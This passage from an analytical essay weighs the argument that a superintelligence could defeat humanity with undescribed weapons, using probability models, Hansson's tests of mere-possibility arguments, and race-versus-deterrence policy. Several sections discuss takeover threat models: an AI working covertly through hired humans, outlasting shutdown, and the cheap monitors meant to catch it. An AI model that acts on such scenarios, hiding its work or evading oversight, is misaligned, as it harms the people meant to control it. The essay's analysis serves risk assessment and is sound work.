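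Running tests side by side does not help when each one depends on the result of the last. A rough formula for the length of a project is

total time = (human thinking time ÷ speed-up) + (rounds of experiment × time per round)

Suppose a project needs ten years of human thought and 200 successive rounds of experiment, each lasting a week. At a speed-up of 10,000, the thinking takes about nine hours, but the experiments still take almost four years. To finish in three months, the AI would have to learn enough from each round to need no more than 13 of them, or shorten the rounds. A more intelligent AI could plausibly do both. Premise 3 depends mainly on how much time this would save, which nobody has measured for a new technology.

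titotal sees a further difficulty for an AI working in secret. If it hires people to do the experiments, they have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why the last attempt went wrong, all at human speed. If it wants an automated laboratory instead, people first have to build that, which titotal thought would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people could simply act as hands for the AI, and that a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" could probably build an automated laboratory in a year or two. titotal doubted that everyone in such a nation would keep the secret, and Kokotajlo agreed that the work would be harder to do covertly.

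A million superintelligences in command of an obedient country may well succeed, but a pathway that starts there skips the steps that sceptics most want explained. For an AI with only stolen computers and hired help, the need for repeated experiments is the best reason anyone has given to doubt premise 3. That reason is weaker for attacks that use only software.

### Reasons not to name a pathway

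A defender may have a pathway in mind but decide not to publish it. Nielsen calls this kind of problem a persuasion paradox. Describing a working route to catastrophe would be the most convincing way to show sceptics that one is possible, but the description could help someone cause it. A responsible writer therefore leaves out the details, and sceptics find the vague version unconvincing. This concern is reasonable for weapons that people could build. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone, including people, so for him a published pathway would be dangerous even if no AI ever rebelled.

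This reply fits awkwardly with the argument that nobody can foresee the decisive weapon, because a person can only hide a weapon they have foreseen. Both replies could be true of different technologies, but a defender who uses both should say which one applies to the case being discussed. Otherwise, as sceptics often complain, no failure to answer could ever count against them.

Secrecy also makes a threat harder to guard against. Frisch and Peierls could list the signs of a German bomb project only because they knew what a bomb required. Kraus similarly uses the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to look for defences. He goes through the obstacles that the fictional AI overcomes and finds measures that might have stopped it, such as tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and cheap AI monitors that read a more powerful system's outputs and emails. A writer can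 often describe where an attack would need access or materials without explaining how to carry it out. If even that is too dangerous, a few trusted experts could examine the pathway in private and report whether it is plausible, although everyone else would have to take their word for it.

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay, which gives its AIs only human-like abilities, avoids the problem by leaving out exotic technology. He asks how many such AIs there would be. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run a great many copies. If training took 10^30 operations and each copy needed 10^14 operations a second, then

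10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 320 million

The company could run about 320 million copies of its AI for a year. Karnofsky thinks a population of that size, working together against humanity, would threaten civilisation even if none of its members was a genius. They could earn or steal money, find human allies, and acquire computers and equipment in places that are hard for governments to reach.

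Both figures are guesses about future systems, and an error in either changes the total in proportion. Karnofsky also has to assume that the copies would cooperate and that people would not switch off the computers the copies started on. But people already take similar steps. Criminals steal money, and rebels find allies and safe territory. Police officers and generals can judge how hard these steps would be, but nobody can judge a weapon that hasn't been described. This makes the scenario a more useful response to the demand for a pathway than the story about nanotechnology.

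### What a failed search proves

Many people have looked for a pathway and not found a convincing one. How much this matters depends on how likely they were to find a pathway if one existed.

Let p be the probability, before any search, that a pathway exists. Let d be the chance that the search would find it if it does. Assume that the searchers never mistake a false pathway for a real one. They can then come back with nothing in two ways. Either there is a pathway and they missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no pathway, which has probability 1 − p. Together these add up to 1 − pd. The probability that a pathway exists, given that the search failed, is therefore

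p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 0.5. If the search had a 10 per cent chance of finding the pathway (d = 0.1), failure lowers the probability only slightly, to 0.47. If d was 0.9, failure lowers it to 0.09. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that d is small.

The value of d should vary with the kind of technology. The RAND team's search had a fair chance of finding a route to extinction through nuclear weapons, because experts have studied these weapons for 80 years. It had almost no chance of finding a weapon based on some unknown effect in biology, because the team did not look for one. The value of d is higher for new combinations of known effects, which military laboratories have long looked for, and close to zero for technologies that people would not recognise even from a description.

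Repeated failures to find a pathway provide much more evidence than a single failure only if the searches are different. If a pathway existed, ten independent searches, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding it, would together have a 65 per cent chance. If all ten failed, the probability that a pathway exists would fall from 0.5 to about 0.26. But if ten teams read the same papers and consider the same three threats, the later searches add almost no evidence, and the probability falls only to about 0.47.

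Secrecy weakens the evidence further. Suppose a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding a pathway if one exists, but the people who find one would publish it only a fifth of the time. An outsider then has an 18 per cent chance of hearing about a pathway that exists, and if they hear nothing, they should lower their estimate that there is one from 0.5 only to about 0.45. Searchers who found nothing should lower theirs to 0.09. A government that had run a thorough secret search could therefore reasonably be much less worried than the public if it had found nothing, or much more worried if it had found a pathway.

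The formula also confirms that premise 4 gives the argument no positive support, because no value of d makes a failed search raise the probability above p. Anyone who wants a higher probability has to argue for a higher p.

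## When an unspecified possibility is a reason to act

Many people draw practical conclusions from the argument without assigning a value to p. They say a superintelligence could find a weapon nobody has thought of, so governments should ban superintelligence or build it first. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) calls this a mere-possibility argument, because it moves from "this could happen" to "this should affect what we do" without a probability or a mechanism.

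The negative version is that nobody should take an action because it can lead to a bad result, and the positive version is that somebody should take it because it can lead to a good one. Both apply to superintelligence. It could find an unknown weapon, which is a reason not to build superintelligence, and an unknown cure for cancer, which is a reason to build it quickly.

Arguments from an unspecified possibility are sometimes sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol and holds it to his head for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should put it down anyway because he loses nothing by doing so.

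People can invent these arguments without limit. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through events nobody can foresee, and so might deciding not to build it. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, concludes that people have to ignore most remote possibilities in order to decide anything. He contrasts the bridge with a genetically altered earthworm that would aerate soil better and eventually replace the common one. He thinks a person could reasonably refuse to release the worm because it might have effects nobody had thought of, even if biologists had answered every specific worry about it.

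Heeding every warning would also have a downside. In 1969 a letter in the journal Nature warned against making polywater, a supposed form of water that might turn all the ordinary water on Earth into polywater and end life. Researchers carried on and soon showed that polywater did not exist. If they had stopped, people might still be afraid of it.

Hansson offers some informal tests for distinguishing cases like the earthworm from cases like the bridge. They show where the argument about superintelligence rests on more than bare possibility, though they do not produce a probability.

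### Do unforeseen defences cancel unforeseen weapons?

A mere-possibility argument fails if an opposite possibility is at least as plausible and at least as important. Hansson applies this test to insect-sized flying robots. Armies could use them to attack, but also to spy, and governments that know more about one another may be less likely to go to war. He leaves open which consideration is stronger, because the test is meant to make people look for the opposite possibility.

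There may be unforeseen defences as well as unforeseen weapons. If all we know is that both could exist, the two possibilities cancel out. A sceptic who points this out fully answers anyone who relies on possibility alone.

However, the four premises include more than the claim that unforeseen technologies are possible. According to premise 1, the superintelligence would be much better than people at searching. If there are a thousand weapons and a thousand defences to find, the side that finds things far faster will have more of both. It can also wait to attack until its weapon is ready, while a defence is useful only if somebody has built it before the attack.

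Having many weapons can also favour the attacker. If a superintelligence has ten different weapons, and defenders have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. But this calculation assumes a separate defence for each weapon. Cutting off the power to an AI's computers, or keeping it away from laboratories, would stop many weapons at once, including ones nobody has imagined. If one such measure has a 90 per cent chance of stopping everything, that chance stays the same however many weapons the AI has.

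A new defence can also make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues list as a possible superweapon a missile shield good enough to stop an enemy from striking back. Its owner could attack without fear of retaliation. An unforeseen defence therefore offsets an unforeseen weapon only if the defence belongs to the side under attack.

The balance changes again if people have superintelligences that really are on their side, because both sides would then search equally well for new technologies. The result would depend on whether attack or defence is easier in the field concerned. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on power grids and similar systems, but nobody can say which side would have the advantage in a field that does not exist yet.

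Unforeseen defences do not offset unforeseen weapons when people face a faster inventor without help and give it time to prepare. They may offset them when people have comparable AI systems, or general defences that work without knowledge of the weapon. Anyone who uses the argument has to say which situation they expect.

A superintelligence might also bring unforeseen benefits that offset the unforeseen dangers. A new medicine, however good, would not make up for the loss of everyone who might take it, but saving humanity from some other catastrophe would be just as important as avoiding that loss. Waiting is still the better choice if the other catastrophe does not come first, because people can usually build the superintelligence later but cannot undo losing a war to it.

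Hansson also asks whether the feared or hoped-for result depends on the action. Supporters of nanotechnology said it could provide cheap desalination, but without an outline of how, biotechnology or something else might do so just as well. The same question applies to a government that wants to avoid an unforeseen weapon by not building a superintelligence. The danger remains if a rival would build one anyway, and the four premises don't establish whether a rival would.

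### Novelty, spread and systems in balance

Unknown dangers come mainly from things nobody has tried. Physicists have sometimes feared that a more powerful particle accelerator would create a kind of matter that swallowed the Earth. They dismissed the fear because particles from space already hit the Earth with at least as much energy without destroying it, which means the accelerator was less novel, in Hansson's terms, than it looked.

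We have no comparable reassurance about superintelligence. Large companies and national research programmes can invent things that no individual could, and none has yet dominated the world, but none of them thinks 10,000 times faster than its rivals, and their members talk, quarrel and leave. Superintelligence therefore easily meets the test of novelty. It will be somewhat less novel if AI systems improve gradually, because each generation gives people some experience of what the next might do.

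A danger also deserves more attention if nothing limits how far it can spread or how long it can last. It is better to apply this test to the machine than to the weapon, because nobody can show that an undescribed weapon has a limited range, so every unspecified danger would pass. Software can copy itself across the world in minutes, and a decisive strategic advantage could in principle last for ever. But a system confined to one building, with no network connection and no control over equipment, has a limited reach for as long as the confinement holds.

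Hansson's remaining test is whether an action disturbs a complex system that has settled into a balance people might not be able to restore. His examples are ecosystems and the atmosphere, and he suggests that the same caution applies to economies. Nuclear deterrence is another such system. Each nuclear power refrains from attacking partly because the other's submarines would survive and strike back, so a way to find every submarine would upset the balance even before anyone attacked. Hansson argues from experience that ecosystems withstand some disturbances and not others, and that people have learned something about which. This is his reply to the objection that in a chaotic world any small act could upset anything.

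A superintelligence thus resembles the earthworm much more than the bridge. That is a reason to take its unforeseen technologies seriously and look for evidence about them, but it does not yet favor any particular policy.

### When "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) thinks people who reason about future technologies often lose track of their own assumptions. They begin a sentence with a development that is merely possible and end it with a consequence that demands attention now, as if the possibility were a fact. One of his examples concerns ageing. If people could ever prevent it, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. When the "if" is dropped, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already treated as an accomplice.

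The argument about unspecified technology is easy to shorten in the same way. Its conclusion that humanity would lose a conflict depends on at least three conditions: somebody builds a superintelligence, a decisive technology exists, and the machine can build that technology in time. People often say instead that a superintelligence "will have" weapons we can't imagine, and they usually leave out the condition that it can build them in time. Nordmann complains of this when he separates what the laws of nature allow from what anyone can make, a distinction that matches the one between premises 2 and 3.

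He contrasts such reasoning with the debate on global warming, in which people checked whether the warming was real before asking how to live in a flooded world, and did not have to assume any scientific breakthrough. He also thinks moral attention is scarce, so considering incredible futures takes time away from technologies that are changing lives today. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) repeats this complaint and notes that most of the scholars who developed methods for studying imagined futures accept that early ethical reflection can become speculative.

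In 2006 Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could prove false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating whatever nobody can rule out as if it were as likely as not. Bostrom's advice looks wise now that AI systems have overtaken mathematicians at solving open problems. But that doesn't show his reasoning was good, because the same argument would have justified thinking about polywater, which turned out not to exist.

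The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that the issue of speculation is a distraction. If ethicists discussed only what already exists, scientists would have no guidance while deciding what to make, and some of the most important ethical work would never begin. She thinks people should focus on whatever matters most, which can include an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

Roache is right that researchers shouldn't avoid a topic just because it is speculative. But her own standard requires some idea of how likely an outcome is, as well as how bad it would be. Without some idea of the likelihood, an unspecified weapon would always get the most attention, because people can imagine its harm to be as large as they like. Nordmann's advice to keep the conditions in view also still holds despite her reply. Researchers can study what would happen if a superintelligence were built without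 assuming that one will be.

### The charge that nothing could prove it wrong

Sceptics often say that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue this at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and are replying to critics who say their work will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables, explain new evidence only after it arrives, and make no testable predictions about AI systems weaker than a superintelligence. They call this method closer to theology than science.

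They mainly argue against the claim that AIs will have alien motives. They compare it to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence. This example has little to do with unforeseen weapons, because it concerns what someone wants rather than what they could do.

Barnett and colleagues accept that if people used genetic engineering to breed ever more intelligent humans, after many generations the enhanced humans "could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily". They accept this without saying how it would happen, but they dispute that the change would come suddenly. They argue that enhanced humans would pass through many intermediate stages, and so would AIs, giving people time to notice problems and correct them. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle of the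 range of power, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world.

Still, part of the charge does apply to the argument about unspecified technology. Premise 2 says that at least one possible device would be decisive. No search can refute this, because the device could always be somewhere people have not looked. A single working example would refute the opposite claim, that no such device exists. The sceptic's position is therefore more testable, but that does not make it more likely to be true. A geologist might have excellent reasons to believe that there is gold somewhere in a mountain range, even though that claim is just as hard to refute.

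Premises 1 and 3 are different because people can test them on existing AI systems. If premise 1 is right, AI systems should surpass experts in field after field as they improve, and find things the experts had missed. They could have failed to do this in mathematics, but they succeeded. Premise 3 suggests that better systems should need fewer rounds of experiment to make a new kind of device work. Laboratories could test this by giving successive AI systems similar design problems and counting the rounds. If systems that are superhuman at theory still needed as many rounds as human teams, defenders of the argument should become less confident. Defenders who dismissed such a result would deserve the charge.

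A claim can also be well supported before anyone can test it directly. Engineers can predict that a dam will fail in a flood larger than any on record, because they have tested the concrete and know how water pressure grows with depth. Barnett and colleagues accept this. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, and ask only that predictions follow from a theory supported by evidence.

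By that standard, the argument is partly supported. There is good evidence that more capable minds discover more, and that technology sometimes jumps far ahead of the trend. But there is no tested theory, comparable to the engineers' theory of concrete, of how much intelligence a decisive weapon requires. The evidence is enough to support the claim that a superintelligence would probably find powerful surprises, but not near-certainty that it would win.

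### One premise, opposite policies

People who accept that a superintelligence would find a decisive technology disagree completely about what to do. A simple model shows why. Imagine two rival countries. Let w be the chance that a superintelligence would supply a decisive technology, c the chance that whoever builds it keeps control of it, and r the chance that the rival builds one if our country holds back. Suppose our country scores +10 if it wins, −10 if the rival wins, and −100 if the machine escapes control. Leaving everything else aside,

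value of building first = w × (10c − 100(1 − c))

value of holding back = w × r × (−10c − 100(1 − c))

If c is 0.9 and r is 0.5, building first is worth −1 × w and holding back −9.5 × w, so our country should build. If c is only 0.7, the figures are −23 × w and −18.5 × w, and it should hold back. The scores are invented, but with any scores w multiplies both values, so greater confidence in an unforeseen weapon makes the decision matter more without changing which option is better.

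Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They believe that with present methods nobody could control one, which puts c close to zero. In the model, holding back is then better for any r below 1. Their policy therefore depends on their separate argument about motives. Someone who puts c at 0.9 would prefer to hold back only if r were below about 5 per cent, which would require a halt that countries could verify and enforce.

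Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt could achieve this. Armed forces want abilities that a halt would forbid, such as hacking, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They add that states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force. This objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal, because he wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the agreement.

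Supporters of racing consider the same weapon and conclude that their own country should have it first. A commission that advises the US Congress on China has proposed a project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. To justify a race, supporters need to believe that their country would keep control of the machine, that a rival would otherwise build it, and that the rival could not stop them. Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race would accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control.

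*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against racing to build superintelligence while granting the two assumptions that make a race attractive. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. But the same assumptions give a rival that is falling behind every reason to attack before the leader finishes. A race also pushes each side to cut corners on keeping the superintelligence under control, and the winning government might use its new power against its own citizens.

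The trap exists even if the weapon does not, because a rival that wrongly believed in the weapon would have the same motive to attack, and an unspecified weapon is especially hard to disprove. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer joint restraint if each could trust the other to hold back, so they have more to gain from ways of checking on each other than from speed. This criticism has less force if the leader could finish in secret or if fear of nuclear retaliation kept the rival from attacking, and a supporter of racing has to show that one of these is true.

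Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the rival's motive to keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, every major power threatens to sabotage any project that seems to be heading for world dominance. Their response would escalate from spying to hidden tampering with the AI's training, then to open cyberattacks on cooling and power supplies, and finally to missiles. They think no country could easily protect itself, since an underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

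This policy suits an unspecified weapon in one respect, because a saboteur who attacks the computers doesn't need to know what the AI would have invented. But the saboteur does need to know when to act, so deterrence depends on rivals seeing one another's progress and reading it correctly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the critical moment would be so hard to recognise that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Frisch and Peierls could tell Britain which mines and purchases to watch, but nobody can draw up such a list for a weapon they can't describe. Governments would have to judge by an AI's general ability, and might bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, data centres far from cities, and telling every side in advance what steps sabotage could involve, so that no country misreads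 one and escalates needlessly.

Others want governments to prepare without first deciding whether to stop or to hurry. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back by the same means. He points out that in military history, being able to adopt an invention has mattered more than making it first, which weakens the case for a race. His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd at RAND, which also produced the extinction study.

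In a video of the testimony, Mitre recommends that officials experiment with the most capable systems, look for possible routes to a wonder weapon, and plan for a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. The search depends on people being able to recognise such a weapon if they found it. That assumption is reasonable for a new combination of known effects, but much less so for a technology they would not believe in even after hearing it described.

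People can plan for a threat without identifying it if they prepare for the damage rather than the cause. Hansson advises engineers to install sprinklers even when they calculate that a fire is very unlikely, because the calculation may have left out some causes, and a sprinkler works whatever started the fire. Backup communications, stores of food and the ability to run a power grid by hand would help in many attacks that nobody has thought of, and in ordinary accidents. Such measures are worth their cost even if the chance of trouble is modest. They would be of little use against a weapon that killed nearly everyone at once.

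A military search for a wonder weapon needs more justification, because a rival may be unable to tell the search from an attempt to build one. Mitre himself warns that countries' beliefs about advanced AI could matter as much as its capabilities, and that a misjudgement could lead a country to strike first.

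## Giving a probability to technologies nobody has named

A government that fears an unknown weapon has to decide how likely such a weapon is. It could ask analysts to list every way a conflict with a superintelligence might end and give each a probability. The list would include engineered disease, cyberattacks, drone swarms and the AI's defeat. Because the analysts could never be sure the list was complete, they would have to add "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all. Its probability is whatever remains after the listed possibilities, and nobody has found a reliable way to decide how much that should be.

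### An entry that predicts nothing definite

Statisticians argued about the catch-all in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). George Barnard said that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage replied that anyone can complete the list by adding a catch-all, "something else", which usually has a very small probability. Barnard then asked how likely a penny is to land heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can answer, because the catch-all does not describe the penny. Dennis Lindley wrote the catch-all's probability as epsilon, a letter mathematicians usually keep for tiny quantities. Barnard pointed out that the probability could be anything up to 1 and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance".

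Many sceptics about superintelligence treat the chance of an unnamed decisive weapon as close to 0, and some believers treat it as nearly 1.

An incomplete list of possibilities can make people far too confident. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who believes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. That would happen about once in 3,000 visits to a careless kitchen and once in ten billion visits to a careful one. If she thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely before the tests and considers no other explanation, she will be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated. Contaminated strips would give five positives every time,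 so they make the result about 3,000 times as likely as a careless kitchen does.

Suppose she had given "something else" a 1 per cent chance before the tests. Let x be the chance of five positives if "something else" is true. The average chance under the two kitchen hypotheses is 0.00016, so

P(something else, given five positives) = 0.01x / (0.01x + 0.99 × 0.00016)

Her 1 per cent probability rises to 98 per cent if x is 1 and falls to 0.6 per cent if x is 0.0001. She can't choose between these values of x until she knows what the "something else" is.

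A laboratory can study a particular virus to learn whether it could spread widely, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether some undescribed technology would be decisive. A failed search for such a technology lowers the probability that one exists, but the less likely the search was to succeed, the smaller the reduction.

The philosopher Abner Shimony advised in 1970 against giving the catch-all any number. Wenmackers and Romeijn follow this advice, keeping its probability above zero but unspecified. The inspector can still say that a careless kitchen is over three million times more likely than a careful one, because that comparison doesn't involve the catch-all. But she can't say how likely a careless kitchen is overall. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another drawback and offers a repair. The standard method guarantees that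 someone who keeps gathering evidence will settle on the true hypothesis if it is on the list, but Wenmackers and Romeijn's version does not.

When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all, the share reserved for hypotheses nobody has named. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off". It suggests how people should react to a newly described weapon. Suppose a believer gives named routes to victory 20 per cent and unnamed ones 40 per cent, and someone then describes a weapon that the believer thinks has a 10 per cent chance of deciding the conflict. The believer moves 10 points from unnamed routes to named ones, so the split becomes 30 and 30 and the total stays at 60 per cent. A sceptic who had given unnamed routes 1 per cent, but also gives the new weapon 10 per cent, cannot take 10 points out of that 1 and would have to admit that the original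 figure was too low.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that a catch-all covering every remaining possibility makes sense, since a person would have to grasp the full set of possibilities to know what was left. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against such catch-alls fails. The dispute matters little here, because Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest version that covers only the broad kinds of possibility a person suspects they have left out. "A weapon nobody has thought of" is a possibility of this kind. It is vague, but so is "some unusual road incident", which a cyclist can still take into account when deciding whether to ride to work.

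They also explain how a decision can reveal what someone thinks of the catch-all. Their example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead under every outcome she can name and still refuse, because she fears outcomes she can't name. Similarly, suppose a government expects to gain 10 points from building a superintelligence in every outcome it can name, and to lose 1,000 if an unnamed weapon defeats humanity. If it refuses to build, it must put the chance of that defeat above about 1 per cent. If it expects to lose only 100 points, refusing implies a chance above about 9 per cent. A refusal depends on both how likely the government thinks defeat is and how bad it thinks defeat would be, so an observer who doesn't know the second can't work out the probability.

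### Missing branches and vivid stories

People also tend to give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault trees* (1978) with a type of diagram engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail. They showed people a tree of reasons a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and on average gave "all other problems" about 8.

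Other people saw the tree with three branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the probability the first group had given them. Without the starting system, ignition and vandalism, that share should have been about 47 per cent, but people gave it 14. Without the battery, fuel system and other engine trouble, it should have been 61 per cent, but people gave it 23. They gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

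Someone who reads a list of three or four ways an AI might win will therefore probably give "something else" too low a probability. But the experiment does not show what the right probability is. The researchers knew they had removed real causes of failure, such as the battery and ignition system, whereas nobody knows whether the list of decisive weapons is missing anything.

The wording of a possibility matters too. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description H brings to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence, s(H), and people compare it with the support for the alternative, A:

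judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

People usually think of more support for a possibility when it is described in more detail. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent. In another, researchers asked 32 men with experience of planning searches about a fictional missing person. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person had left.

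Either side can benefit from this effect, even by accident. A defender can divide "an unnamed technology" into new combinations of known effects, discoveries in biology and ways of influencing minds, and it will seem more likely without any new evidence. A sceptic can do the same for "people stop the AI" by describing power cuts, inspections and help from other AI systems. No standard correction exists, because the error is sometimes in the opposite direction. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probabilities for two alternatives, one of which had to be true, sometimes added up to less than 100 per cent and sometimes to more.

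Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer was 0.14 per cent. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations, and the average was 0.47 per cent. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the break, but the longer story can't be more likely, because the break happens in both.

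Yudkowsky's story about proteins and molecular machines could have the same effect. Each extra step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. A reader who finds it convincing may overestimate its probability and underestimate the probability of everything outside it, and it is hard to know which mistake is larger.

### A calculation with the steps written out

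The numbers in this example are illustrative. In the earlier formula for an AI's chance of winning, give the named routes 20 per cent and write u for the chance that an unnamed route works if they fail. Then

P(win) = 0.2 + 0.8u

The total is 0.24 if u is 0.05, 0.60 if u is 0.5, and 0.96 if u is 0.95. Two people who agree about every known weapon can therefore reach opposite conclusions, one that humanity would probably win and the other that it would almost certainly lose.

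It helps to divide u into steps, each conditional on the success of the earlier ones. A suitable technology here means an unnamed one that would defeat today's defences.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Confident estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable technology exists | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| The AI discovers one | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| The AI builds it in time | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| It succeeds against countermeasures | 0.5 | 0.95 |
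| u (all four steps) | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| P(win), including named routes | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Even 95 per cent confidence in every step leaves humanity with a 15 per cent chance.

The division also shows which evidence would change the answer most. Starting from the cautious estimates, becoming certain that a suitable technology exists raises u only from 0.14 to 0.175, while increasing the chance of building it in time from 0.5 to 0.9 raises u to about 0.25. The division also partly addresses the problem that evidence can hardly change the probability of a catch-all, because researchers can test existing AI systems on discovering and building things.

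These estimates have to assume that the named routes have already failed. Suppose there is an even chance that people are watching the AI closely. If they aren't, named routes work 35 per cent of the time and unnamed ones 60 per cent. If they are, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. Named routes then work 20 per cent of the time overall, as before, and the simple average for unnamed routes is 35 per cent. But if the named routes have failed, people were probably watching closely, so u is only about 30 per cent.

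### Whether multiplying steps makes the answer too low

Yudkowsky has warned about this kind of calculation, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and so about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won the nomination.

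One mistake in such forecasts is failing to update after each imagined success. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start. Likewise, an AI that has discovered a decisive technology and built it without being stopped has shown that it can outwit people, so its chance of overcoming their countermeasures might be 80 per cent rather than 50. That would raise the cautious estimate of u from 0.14 to 0.22.

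Another mistake is dividing a step too finely. Suppose someone splits "builds it in time" into getting materials, finding helpers, finishing the experiments and avoiding notice. Each would need a probability of about 0.84 for the product to match the original 0.5. People often hesitate to give numbers that high, and anyone who gives 0.7 for each ends up with 0.24. A forecaster can also err by multiplying the probabilities of the steps for one weapon and forgetting that the AI could try others. The table avoids this only because its steps refer to any suitable technology.

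Multiplying lowers the probability of whichever outcome someone has divided into steps, so it doesn't always favour the sceptic. Someone could argue that to survive, people have to notice the danger, agree on a response, carry it out and finish in time. At 0.7 for each step, humanity's chance of survival is only 24 per cent. A sensible check is to estimate both outcomes this way and see whether the two probabilities add up to 1.

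The steps can also depend on one another in ways that are easy to miss. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four protections all fail. Scientific progress might stall before AI becomes extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. Otherwise, AI systems might have goals that leave people safe, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each protection has a 50 per cent chance of working when those before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent.

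Grossi objects that people might need safe AI systems to detect dangerous ones. If nobody has managed to make AI systems safe, the chance of detecting dangerous ones should be lower, perhaps 25 per cent. The chance of destruction then rises to about 9 per cent. Grossi adds that attempting one protection can weaken another. If people tried to ban AI research and failed, they might understand the resulting systems less well and find them harder to control, an effect that no single chain of probabilities captures.

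These objections are good reasons to choose the numbers carefully, but they don't make it wrong to multiply them. Every step in the table is necessary, and a single overall guess can hide a weak step. Someone who says "95 per cent" without dividing the claim into steps may never have considered how the AI would build anything.

### Published estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chances of an existential catastrophe within the next century, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces these estimates. Ord put the risk from unforeseen dangers of human origin at about 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics and more than 30 times as high as for nuclear war. Ord put the risk from AI with the wrong goals at 1 in 10 and the total from all causes at 1 in 6, but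 meant the figures only as rough orders of magnitude.

Ord's figure for unforeseen dangers is not an estimate of u. If an AI with the wrong goals destroyed humanity with an unknown weapon, the catastrophe would come under his entry for AI, because people have foreseen the AI, if not the weapon. His figure is also the probability that a catastrophe will happen, whereas u applies once a conflict is under way and the named routes have failed. The figure does show that a careful writer can give the catch-all a substantial probability without making it close to 1.

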